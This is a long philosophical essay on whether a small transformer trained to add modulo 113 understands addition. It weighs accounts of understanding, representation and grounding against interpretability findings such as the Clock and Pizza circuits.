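The network also can't correct a bad explanation or notice that it has one. A student who believes that 55 + 71 makes 13 modulo 113 because the digits add up in some special way can learn from a single counterexample. The network can learn from a counterexample only through further training, which changes its weights without having it compare two explanations. Khalifa's idea of ruling out bad explanations has only a faint parallel here, since the finished network compares 113 candidate answers.

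Hills's list excludes the pocket calculator, which can neither follow nor give explanations. But the calculator partly meets the same two conditions as the network does, for the same reason, so the list gives no grounds for ranking the network above it. Anyone who says the network understands why 55 and 71 make 13 would have to reject most of Hills's list. A defender could still say that the network understands addition in some sense that doesn't involve understanding why.

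### Freeborn's thinner account

Freeborn offers a sense of this kind. He wants his notion of systematic understanding to apply to machines as well as people, so he avoids any condition that only a human mind could meet. A system understands a property of its target, on his account, to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
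2. The model systematically tracks the property, without memorising it.
3. Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the parts of the model with the parts of the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

He tested the idea by training a network to add modulo 113. It had two layers instead of one and no equals sign in its input, and he trained it with weight decay on 60 per cent of the sums. It fitted those sums quickly, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low for a long time before rising sharply. Nanda and colleagues saw no such delay with that share of the data, which also suggests that the delay depends heavily on the details of the set-up.

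Freeborn then looked for a pattern in the network's scores. For each possible answer, the scores form a grid with one entry for every pair of inputs. Any such grid is a combination of waves, each with one frequency for the first number and one for the second, and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible frequency pairs. If the scores depend only on the sum of the two numbers, the two frequencies must match, which leaves 113 frequency pairs. A memorised table would spread over many frequency pairs, but the network's scores were concentrated on a few.

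This shows that the scores have the right structure, and for Freeborn that is the main point. He did not trace the circuit or switch off parts of the network, so the evidence that such a structure produces the answers still comes mostly from Nanda and colleagues.

The network meets the four conditions fairly easily. Its model is the function it has learnt and the internal signals that support that function. The bridge principles are the fixed symbol for each number, the fixed place for each answer and the rule that the answer with the highest score is the output. The system derives an answer by running the network.

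The second condition is harder to test than it looks. One of Freeborn's tests, which exposes the cow classifier, is to change something that shouldn't matter. For addition, one could double every number, so that 55 + 71 = 13 becomes 110 + 29 = 26. The network gets that right too, but so does a complete table of sums, because it contains every answer. On a task this small, only his other test, whether the stored description grows with the number of examples, can distinguish the network from the table.

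Freeborn counts the links between model and target as part of the system only if they are fixed in advance and run automatically as part of its normal operation. An analysis that researchers carry out afterwards can show what is in the network, but it doesn't add to what the network can do. So when Nanda and colleagues explain the waves, their explanation doesn't count as the network's own.

Freeborn's own examples show how hard this line is to draw. In one, a network with 4,481 adjustable numbers learns the shape of a ring doughnut from values at separate points in space, and a second program then turns what it has learnt into a surface and counts the holes. Freeborn concludes that the system understands that the shape has one hole. But he treats the second program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a tool, the system never derives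 the number of holes, and the fourth condition fails. The addition network avoids this problem because it outputs the answer itself.

Freeborn's account deliberately omits much of what other philosophers require for understanding. It doesn't require conscious awareness, language, an explanation or the psychological skills that some accounts emphasise. It also doesn't require knowledge of causes, though Freeborn mentions this as a possible extension. He adds that meeting his conditions is not enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding.

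The resulting notion covers a lot of unspoken skill. Honeybees returning from a good patch of flowers perform a dance whose angle and duration show where the patch is, and other bees combine several dances to work out where to fly. Freeborn regards the colony as having a model of space, although no single bee can do the trigonometry. The addition network is similar, except that researchers can read its trigonometry from the weights.

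This account is too thin to settle the dispute over Hills's abilities, and it isn't meant to. A critic can accept that the network meets all four conditions and still deny that it understands why 55 + 71 makes 13. But the critic can no longer say that the network has nothing in common with someone who understands addition, because both get their answers by using a model that follows the structure of the task.

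### Where the case falls in the review by Chen and colleagues

Chen, Grimm and colleagues try to stop people in this debate from talking past each other by classifying the existing accounts of understanding, without defending any one of them. On model-based accounts, understanding depends on what is inside a system, while on ability-based accounts it depends on what the system can do. Either kind can also include requirements about the system's history or subjective experience.

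They recommend settling five things in order: which system the claim is about, what that system is supposed to understand, which notion of understanding the claim uses, whether the evidence fits that notion and the breadth of the claim, and finally the verdict.

The model-based account supports attributing understanding to the addition network. Chen and colleagues raise the problem that a system might contain the right information without using it, like a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. The ablations show that the network does use its information, since its performance collapses without the five frequencies.

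On ability-based accounts, whether the addition network understands depends on which abilities count. If answering unseen sums correctly is enough, the network passes. If understanding requires answering questions about what would happen under different conditions, the network passes when only the numbers change but fails when the circle does. If understanding requires giving explanations, it fails. Chen and colleagues note that researchers often test a system on cases unlike its training data, but no such cases exist for the addition network, because its training examples were a random sample of all the sums it can take as input.

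The review also advises narrowing a claim until it fits the evidence. The evidence here supports a claim about adding whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. "The network understands modular addition" is too broad because it suggests any modulus, and "the network understands arithmetic" is much too broad.

Which account is preferable depends partly on what the system is for. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most for a tool, while internal structure may matter more when the system itself is being studied. For a therapist or companion, history and experience may matter too. Adding on a circle doesn't require a neural network, and researchers built this one to study its internals, so a model-based account is the natural choice. That is a reason to find the model-based verdict useful, but it doesn't show that the network understands in Hills's sense.

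The choice of system also matters. The claim that one-layer transformers in general understand their task would be false, since many only memorise. Chen and colleagues also allow claims that a combination of machines and people understands something, even if no single member does. Together, the network and Nanda and colleagues can compute every sum, explain each one and say what would change on a larger circle. That combination has all six of Hills's abilities, but the researchers already had them before they trained the network.

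## Whether the circuit is about numbers, and whether understanding needs consciousness

Freeborn counts the fixed symbol for each number as one of the links between the addition network and its subject. But the network's inputs are 113 arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the network marks which number each one stands for. The researchers decided, for example, which symbol would stand for 55. So someone could accept everything that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights and still ask whether the circuit is about numbers.

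### The relabelling problem

Suppose the researchers had shuffled the symbols before training, so that the symbol for 55 stood for 8, the symbol for 71 stood for 102, and so on for every input and answer. If they had also rearranged the starting weights to match, training would have gone through the same steps and produced the same network, with its inputs and outputs in a different order.

Some changes of name don't even need a new network. Doubling every number in a correct sum gives another correct sum, and so does multiplying every number by any other whole number from 1 to 112. So the finished network's symbols can be matched with the numbers from 0 to 112 in 112 ways that make all 12,769 answers correct, and the researchers' way is one of them. The symbol for 0 is the same in all of them, because adding 0 never changes anything, but any other symbol could stand for 1. The network's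 frequencies also depend on the choice. They are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 under the researchers' labels, and 7, 39, 36, 21 and 26 if each symbol stands for double its original number.

The structure doesn't settle which operation the network performs, either. Start with 1 and keep multiplying by 3, subtracting 113 as often as necessary to stay below 113. The list begins like this:

| Place in the list | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
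|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 17 | 51 | 40 | 7 |

The powers of 3, taken modulo 113, go through every number from 1 to 112 exactly once and then return to 1. You can multiply two of these numbers by adding their places in the sequence. For example, 9 is in place 2 and 27 is in place 3, so their product is in place 5, which holds 17. Ordinary multiplication gives 243, and subtracting 113 twice leaves 17. The places start again after 112. The numbers 57 and 14 are in places 100 and 20, which add up to 120, so their product is in place 8, which holds 7. Ordinary multiplication gives 798, which is seven times 113 plus 7.

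Multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 113 is therefore addition modulo 112 with the numbers relabeled, and if a network receives only arbitrary symbols, nothing in its training data distinguishes the two. Addition modulo 113 likewise matches multiplication of the powers of 4 modulo 227. For example, 1 + 3 = 4 becomes 4 × 64 = 29, since 256 − 227 is 29. The weights that add 55 and 71 could equally be multiplying the 55th and 71st powers of 4. Nanda and colleagues call the operation addition because they know how they made the training data.

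This is an example of a general difficulty, which Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, traces back at least to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Max Newman. Two sets of things correspond in structure if they can be matched so that relations within the first set mirror relations within the second. Such matches are easy to find. For example, a ring of 113 chairs matches the network's symbols as well as the numbers do, but nobody thinks the network is about chairs.

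The more relations a subject contains, the fewer alternative interpretations fit the same data. In Othello, rotating the board 180 degrees or flipping it across either diagonal turns every legal game into another legal game, so a network trained on lists of moves can't distinguish between those versions of the board. But most other ways of shuffling the 64 squares would produce illegal games. The words of a whole language are related in so many ways that perhaps no shuffle would preserve all the relations. If so, the relations would fix each word's place among the other words, but they still wouldn't determine which things outside the language the words are about.

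### The Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room, the thought experiment behind Bishop's view that no computer understands anything, presses the same worry much further. Searle published it in 1980, and the argument has roughly these steps:

1. A computer running a program only handles symbols according to rules, without using what they mean.
2. A man who knows no Chinese could do the same by hand with a rulebook, and his written answers could pass for a native speaker's.
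3. He would still not understand Chinese.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that he lacks.
5. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

The first step fits the trained addition network well, since its weights process every symbol the same way, whatever it stands for. The second is easier to imagine here than in Searle's own case. A clerk with the network's weights on paper would need a little over a quarter of a million multiplications for one sum. At ten seconds each, that would take her about a month without a break.

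The clerk would understand how to multiply decimals, but she wouldn't need to know that the symbols on her slips stood for numbers. If she did enough sums, she might discover that the symbols form a ring and that one of them leaves every other symbol unchanged. But she could never tell which symbol was the 1, because 112 of them fit equally well. So the third step also seems right, at least about her.

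Most critics reject the fourth step. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the man's head would now contain a second system, whose understanding he doesn't share.

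The systems reply is the natural answer to Searle for the addition network. Nobody claims that the chip doing the multiplications understands addition, so the clerk who takes its place doesn't have to either. On this view, any understanding would belong to the whole system, but that doesn't show there is any. The circuit gives a reason to think there is some because, unlike a list of answers, it works by the structure of addition. Searle could answer that this structure is still only a matter of how symbols combine, and the relabelling problem supports him, because the same structure fits subjects other than addition.

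Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, thinks the argument gets much of its force from picturing a person leafing through a rulebook someone else wrote. In that rulebook, "mountain" and "river" are separate symbols with no systematic relation between them. Kim cites the addition network as a vivid contrast, because nobody wrote its procedure and training gave its symbols a geometry.

This weakens the picture of a clerk with a rulebook more than it weakens the argument. Once training ends, the weights are as fixed as any rulebook, and the clerk learns nothing about sums just because nobody wrote the weights. Kim claims that Searle's conclusion needs a new defence for systems that learn, but doesn't claim to have refuted him. The paper also proposes separating three questions: whether a system captures the structure of its subject, whether it has access to its own internal states, and whether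 it has experiences. On this division, the man in the room has experiences but captures almost none of the structure of Chinese. The addition network captures a structure very well, but nothing in its circuit gives it access to its own states.

### Grounding the symbols

Another reply to Searle is to put the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Stevan Harnad called the lack of such a connection the symbol grounding problem. As Travis explains in *Could a Language Model Know What a Dog Is?*, Harnad thought it difficult to learn a foreign language from a dictionary written only in that language, but impossible to learn a first language that way. Someone who already has a language can try to link the new words to something familiar. Someone with no first language has nothing to link them to, so each word leads only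 to more words.

A table of sums is like a dictionary for someone with no first language, because it defines each symbol only by how it combines with the others. Children learn "one" with a single apple in front of them and "two" when somebody adds another, so they can tell which numeral means 1. The addition network has no such link between symbols and quantities, though a network that received pictures of dots instead of arbitrary symbols would.

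Bender and Koller's octopus is in the same position with the word "coconut", which it has seen only in telegraph messages. One might reply that the octopus has an indirect link to coconuts, because people use the word more when coconuts are around. Williams thinks this reply faces a serious difficulty, because people often talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary.

### Whether sharing the structure is enough

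Some philosophers think that numbers, unlike coconuts, have nothing more to them than their structure. In 1965, Paul Benacerraf imagined two children who are taught that numbers are sets, but whose teachers use different sets for the same numbers. The children agree on every sum but disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17, and nothing in arithmetic can settle it. Benacerraf concluded that numbers aren't sets, and that their positions in a structure are what matter in arithmetic.

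On this view, the relabelling problem looks much less serious. Addition modulo 112 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 113 have the same structure. A mathematician can study that structure in general without choosing between the two, so we shouldn't require that choice of the network either.

But the network shares only part of the structure of the numbers. Among the ordinary whole numbers, 1 is special because it comes next after 0. On the circle, 1 is special under multiplication, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing, but addition alone doesn't distinguish it from the other nonzero positions. So even if structure is all there is to numbers, the network's subject is a circle of 113 positions, of which only 0 is special, and not the numbers 0 to 112 as people know them.

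A revolving platform with a ring of 113 chairs has the structure too, and it can even add if someone turns it 55 places and then 71. Anyone who thinks the network represents numbers and the platform doesn't therefore needs an account of what it takes to represent numbers, as well as a view about what numbers are.

### Tests for representation

Williams answers that a system has to exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. A rat's brain contains cells that are each active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In some models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these links between cells to find the shortest way to a goal. If these models are right, the pattern of links represents the layout of the rat's surroundings.

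Williams divides exploitation into two parts. First, the system's processing has to respond to the internal relations. If someone's neurons differed slightly in colour, the shades might happen to mirror relations between objects in the room, but they would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Second, the system's success has to depend on how well the internal structure matches the external one. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this match would not affect how well the frog caught flies.

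The addition network does well on the first question, whether its circuit is about numbers. Its later stages combine positions on the circles, and its performance collapses when the circles are removed. A more direct test would be to move the internal point for 55 to the position for 56 on each of the five circles, changing nothing else. If the network adds the way Nanda and colleagues describe, its answer to 55 + 71 (modulo 113) should change from 13 to 14.

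The second part is harder, because the match with one structure may be a side effect of a match with another. Language models represent words for similar colours by similar patterns of activity. This could mean that the models have a map of the colours, or only that people use words for similar colours in similar sentences. Williams suggests adjusting a model's internal structure so that it matches one of the two structures better and the other worse, to see which change helps more. This could work with capital cities, because facts and word use sometimes differ. Texts may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital.

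Williams discusses an experiment in which researchers pushed the activity of two language models away from the pattern that fitted a city's real latitude and longitude. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. This is only partial evidence, because the researchers didn't make the same comparison for patterns of word use and so couldn't show that the geography was what mattered. Williams concludes that text-only models may represent the world, and that finding out will take more experiments of this kind.

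No such experiment could show whether the addition network's circuit is about numbers or symbols. The table of symbols and the table of sums match perfectly, so any change that brought the network closer to one would bring it equally close to the other.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature. The table applies them to the network's position on its five circles after it has combined the two numbers.

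| Condition | What it requires | In the addition network |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state reduces uncertainty about the feature | The position singles out one of the 113 answers |
| Exploitability | The system can use that information | The output stage compares the position with every candidate |
| Behaviour | Using it makes robust behaviour possible | The network gets nearly every sum right, including those outside its training data |
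| Role | The state is part of the mechanism behind the behaviour | Removing the five frequencies reduces performance to chance |

Yetman measures information by the formula

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The uncertainty about the answer is the same 6.82 bits as for an entry in the full table, and an exact position on the circles removes all of it.

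The network therefore meets all four of Yetman's conditions, but it meets them equally well under the other descriptions. Renaming the answers one for one doesn't change the amount of information, so the same position also carries 6.82 bits about a power of 4 modulo 227. The other three conditions still hold after the renaming. This isn't a flaw in Yetman's account, which is meant to separate representation from table look-up and deliberately leaves open what language models represent and whether they understand it.

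One of Yetman's examples comes close to a relabelling test in a language model. Researchers gave a GPT model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time. When the researchers reassigned the names to different codes while preserving the relations between colours, the score was 36 per cent. When they reassigned the names at random, it fell to 13 per cent.

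The model evidently used the structure of the colours, since it could hardly have memorised the new pairs. But it used the colour words just as readily for the wrong colours, as long as the pattern held. Within each test, the link between names and codes came from the sixty examples.

### What training selects for

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) look for this kind of tie in a system's history. On their account, an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and has a suitable history of selection. They think language models can meet both conditions through fine-tuning (further training after a model has learnt to predict text), and in limited domains without it.

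Selection matters because it gives a state a function, and a state with a function can fail to perform it. Frogs snap at small black flying things because these have usually been flies, which fed the frogs. A frog that snaps up something inedible has therefore made a mistake, even though it reacted as it always does. Beckmann and Queloz use the same idea to argue that a language model's internal states can be right or wrong, because training keeps the states that help and changes the ones that don't.

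This separates the network from the revolving chairs. Training strengthened the five frequencies because they led to right answers. If damage to the weights made the network wrongly answer 14 to 55 + 71, something in it would have failed to do what training had selected it to do. The chairs can break, but they can get a sum wrong only if people use them to add.

History could also settle what the symbols stand for. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that puts certain pictures into "class 949". On this view, the class stands for strawberries because its training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. Similarly, one symbol in the addition network would stand for 55 and another for 71 because the researchers used them that way when they generated the sums. The same weights would be about multiplication if they had come from a table of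 powers of 4. A copy of the network would work in the same way as the original, but what it was about would depend on where its weights came from.

The strawberries, however, helped to cause their pictures, while the number 55 doesn't cause anything. The causal chain leads back only to the researchers and the program that generated the sums. If that program had wrongly listed 55 + 71 as 14, training would have rewarded the network for answering 14. Williams makes a similar point about language models by imagining that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but few people have heard about it. A model that answers "Warsaw" still succeeds if its only task is to predict text, but fails if its task is to give true answers. Which task it has depends on whether its training rewarded likely words or true answers.

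*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises this objection to the selection account. It argues that a language model trained only to predict text represents which words occur together, and that fine-tuning leads it to represent what people believe rather than the world. By the same reasoning, the addition network would represent the researchers' list of answers. Because the list is correct, the difference has no practical effect here, but it is relevant to which rule the network follows.

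Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that any theory of grounding is one more description in words, and words can't produce the contact with the world that they describe. That is true, but a theory can correctly describe a process without producing it, as a theory of digestion can.

The selection account seems to give the best case for saying the circuit is about numbers. It makes the circuit's link to numbers depend on the researchers, but that doesn't rule it out. Chen and colleagues note that on one common view, people can refer to Napoleon only because they belong to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to him. But people can usually say more about what they mean, while the network has only its 113 symbols and the ways they combine.

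### Grasping as a conscious state

Even a complete theory of what the circuit represents might not settle whether the network understands anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have internal states with content without understanding language or being conscious. Some philosophers think understanding also requires consciousness.

*The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (Bourget, 2015) begins with Jane, who has smoked for over fifteen years and knows all about the dangers. She quits when a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer. She already believed that smoking was dangerous, so Bourget thinks her grasp of the danger changed. He compares two theories of grasping. On the inferential theory, grasping a thought means being able to draw the right conclusions from it and use it in decisions. On the phenomenal theory, which he defends, it means having a certain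 kind of conscious experience.

Bourget's later paper, *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, includes the case of Tara, a twelve-year-old who reads that the sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the earth. She believes it and is good enough at mathematics to reason with it, but she doesn't appreciate how big the sun is until she sees a scale drawing. Bourget sees no matching improvement in her ability to draw conclusions, so he thinks the difference lies in what she consciously experiences. He names Grimm, Wilkenfeld and Hills as defenders of the rival theory.

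He also lists Galen Strawson's 1994 work among related views. Strawson compares a Frenchman and an Englishman who knows no French, both listening to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ because only the Frenchman understands the news. Chen and colleagues suggest that this kind of difference may partly explain why people find the Chinese Room persuasive, since a Chinese speaker would experience the messages quite differently from the man with the rulebook.

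Bourget concludes that with large numbers, people mostly grasp symbols and the rules for using them, which makes it harder to contrast the network with people. He can calculate with the sun's volume of 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, but he doubts that he grasps it. He says his thoughts would be the same if the numeral stood for a number ten times as large. He adds that 7 × 100 = 700 is obvious, while the same fact in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, is not. Both should be equally obvious if people grasped the numbers themselves.

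This is the relabelling problem again, in a human mind. Few people can picture 55 things as distinct from 56, so someone who works out 55 + 71 on the circle is probably also following rules for numerals most of the time. On Bourget's theory, that person may grasp the rules but have only a weak grasp of the numbers. The network would grasp neither unless it were conscious. The theory therefore gives a reason to deny that the network understands addition, but it also implies that few people who are good at such sums fully understand them.

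### The case for ability or structure

Defenders of the inferential theory can say that Tara did gain some abilities. After seeing the drawing, she could probably spot a picture in which the sun was too small, or choose suitable balls for a model. On Strevens's account, which ties grasping to recognising instances, her grasp has improved. Jane's case also suits the inferential theory fairly well, since the clearest change in her was that she began to act on what she knew.

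Bourget admits that it isn't obvious how the phenomenal theory covers every case. In one of his examples, a student named Sue can't tell whether a tricky philosophical claim is true, but after years of training she sees that it is. The most noticeable change is in what she can work out. Bourget says she now grasps the claim's whole logical structure at once. That could be a change in her experience, but it could just as well be what the new ability feels like.

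A common objection to the phenomenal theory is that the feeling of understanding is unreliable. People often feel they understand something and then can't explain it. Bourget can accept this, because he thinks grasping is purely mental and doesn't require truth. A person can grasp Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, and would still grasp it if it turned out to be false. But if understanding why something is so requires a true explanation, as some philosophers think, then it requires more than grasping.

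Chen and colleagues mention another possibility, that experience may be needed to acquire understanding without being part of it. Perhaps nobody can form an adequate idea of love without having been in love, even though the understanding consists in the idea and not in the feeling. It seems doubtful that addition on a circle requires experience even in this way, because the network learned a correct procedure from symbols alone. The case for experience is much stronger for love, or for what red looks like.

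*Why Mary left her room* takes its title from a thought experiment about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. It follows Bourget in treating grasping as a conscious experience, and argues that knowing things and grasping them are separate aims of inquiry. If so, the dispute over the circuit is partly about whether "understanding" means knowing or grasping.

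### What circuit evidence can show about each view

Someone who defines understanding by structure can conclude the most from the circuit. But because of the relabelling problem, they can conclude only that the network understands the structure of addition, unless the history of the symbols makes them about numbers.

If understanding consists of abilities, the circuit matters less, because anyone can check the network's answers directly. The circuit is more useful for finding abilities the network lacks, such as recognising when a sum has gone all the way round the circle.

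The phenomenal theory implies that an unconscious network grasps nothing. Its defenders can accept every measurement and still conclude nothing about whether the network grasps addition, because ablations don't show whether there is anything it is like to be a network. Chen and colleagues note that no account or measure of subjective experience is widely accepted. The theory doesn't show that this network is unconscious either. Few people would think that a small network for adding on a circle has experiences, but their view isn't based on the circuit.

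Chen and colleagues also warn that trying to build machines that understand in the experiential sense raises an ethical question about what people would owe to sentient machines. The concern comes from the experience, so it would apply to a sentient machine even if it couldn't add, but not to a network that understood addition without experiencing anything.

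## Which rule the network follows

Anyone who says the addition network understands a principle should be able to say which one. "Add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" gives the same answers as "turn through both angles", but a person could know either rule without knowing the other.

### Three levels of description

The vision scientist David Marr argued in 1982 that an information-processing machine can be explained at three levels. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies his levels to neural networks. Here are the three levels for the addition network and for a pocket calculator adapted to the 113-number circle.

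| Level | Question | Addition network | Adapted calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it compute, and why? | Sums modulo 113 | Sums modulo 113 |
| Algorithmic | With what representations and steps? | Positions on five circles, combined by trigonometry | Binary digits, added with carries |
| Implementation | In what physical form? | Multiplications on a computer chip | Logic gates |

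The complete table of 12,769 sums shows what both devices compute but not which algorithm each one uses, and the claim about understanding depends on the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can read every weight in a network, and so know practically everything about its implementation, but may still not know what algorithm the weights carry out.

### Fitting a rule and following it

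In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke describes a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person says 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. In that case the answer should have been 5. Every earlier sum the person has done fits both operations, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that the person meant "plus".

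The person can't settle this by citing another rule, such as counting on from 68, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. Pointing to the answers the person would give to new sums isn't enough either. People make mistakes and can only deal with numbers up to a certain size, so what they would say differs from what they should say.

The addition network was in a similar position when it had fitted only its training sums. Each of the other 8,900 or so sums has 113 possible answers, so the number of different tables of answers that agree with the training data has more than 18,000 digits. Ordinary modular addition is one of these tables. But once researchers have checked every sum the network can take, there are no larger sums left on which it could have been "quadding".

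It is unclear whether the network follows a particular rule or only fits it. To follow a rule, a system has to use it to get its answers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs. Its answers may fit a rule about pointy and floppy ears as well as they fit a rule about slitted and round pupils. Testing it on a photograph of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule its answers fit, but not how it gets them.

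### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks that have learned the same table can apparently compute their answers in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of small transformer trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network Nanda and colleagues analysed. The other had fixed attention that weighted both numbers equally. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and usually arranged the numbers in circles.

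Nanda and colleagues found a procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It adds two angles to reach a point on the rim of the circle. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks with fixed attention use another procedure, the Pizza, which works with points inside the circle.

The Pizza is easiest to follow on a clock face. The midpoint of a straight line between 10 and 2 lies directly below the 12. The midpoints for 11 and 1 and for 4 and 8 lie on the same vertical line through the centre, and each of these pairs adds up to 12. Pairs that add up to 1 on the clock, such as 11 and 2, have their midpoints on a slightly tilted line. Each answer has its own line, and the narrow regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. The network only has to compute which slice the midpoint is in.

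It can do this without multiplying one signal by another. The midpoint between 55 and 71 on the 113-number circle lies in the direction of 63, and doubling that angle gives 126, which is the same position as 13. To double an angle t, the network can use the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

where the vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. Two neurons can do this between them, because each replaces negative totals with zero and one of them can receive the signal with its sign reversed.

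The weakness of the Pizza is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, where all the slices meet. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The two procedures therefore give a candidate answer c different scores:

Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the modulus and k is the frequency of the circle. On the basic 113-number circle, the Clock gives every right answer a score of 1. The Pizza gives the right answer a score of 0.90 for 55 + 71 but only 0.014 for 55 + 111, because 55 and 111 are almost opposite each other on the circle. Using several circles helps here too, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

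Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart. On their scale from 0 to 1, a high value means that the distance between the two numbers hardly affects the score of the right answer. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

The researchers also nudged the internal points for the two numbers. In the Pizza, nudging either point has the same effect because the network adds them, whereas in the Clock the effect of moving one depends on where the other is. The two effects were 99 per cent similar in the network with fixed attention and 33 per cent similar in the other.

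Finally, they kept only one circle at a time. The network with fixed attention then got 32.8 per cent of all sums right and failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. The Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in this network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. With three circles, the network's accuracy rose to 91.4 per cent. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get every sum right.

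The researchers could move networks from one procedure to the other by gradually adjusting the strength of attention, and the switch was fairly sharp. They suspect that some networks use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Many networks used neither. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but only about a third of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy met their strict standard for circularity. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

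### A scheme that covers both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same method, although they look different in detail. They compare this to a standard way of searching a road network, in which a program visits all the neighbouring towns first, then their neighbours, and so on. Programmers can store the list of towns in different ways, but the search is the same.

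The proposed method is a loose version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers meet each condition, but only 10 meets both. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. It can't work exactly for 113, which is prime.

According to McCracken and colleagues, networks use sets of numbers that are close together on one of the circles instead of sets with the same remainder. The nearest neighbours of 13 are 5 and 21 on the circle with frequency 14, and 55 and 84 on the circle with frequency 35. If one group of neurons narrowed the answer to 5, 13 or 21 and another narrowed it to 13, 55 or 84, together they would single out 13. Real neurons respond to much wider sets, so the network needs more circles.

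McCracken and colleagues proved that the network needs only a few frequencies. By their formula, for a modulus of 113, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give the right answer a 90 per cent chance of outscoring every other answer by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether the networks were supposed to use the Clock or the Pizza.

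A description this general could fit almost any network that adds with waves, so we should expect it to cover both procedures. It is still a substantive claim, because it predicts how many frequencies a network will learn and would not fit a network that just stored a list of answers.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers go further and argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. If attention has already added the angles, the signals that reach the neurons should lie on the rim of a circle. They downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock and found that those signals filled a disc, as they do in a Pizza. They then trained hundreds of networks and found the two designs almost indistinguishable at this stage.

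This is good evidence that the neurons, not attention, do most of the combining of the numbers, at least in these networks. It leaves intact most of what Nanda and colleagues reported, including the few frequencies, the waves of the sum and the final comparison with every candidate. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, measured how the finished scores behave. Two networks can pass similar signals to their neurons and still produce different patterns of scores.

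### The dispute over shuffles

Another task led to a longer disagreement. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result. Small networks can learn the table of all 14,400 pairs in the same way as a table of sums.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a procedure for this task and many others with a similar structure. Under this procedure, the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix of every candidate answer. On the 113-number circle, the matrices describe rotations, so the Clock is a special case of this procedure.

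Their evidence resembled that for the addition circuit. Two kinds of matrix accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the product of the more important kind raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing what was noise under the theory did not raise it.

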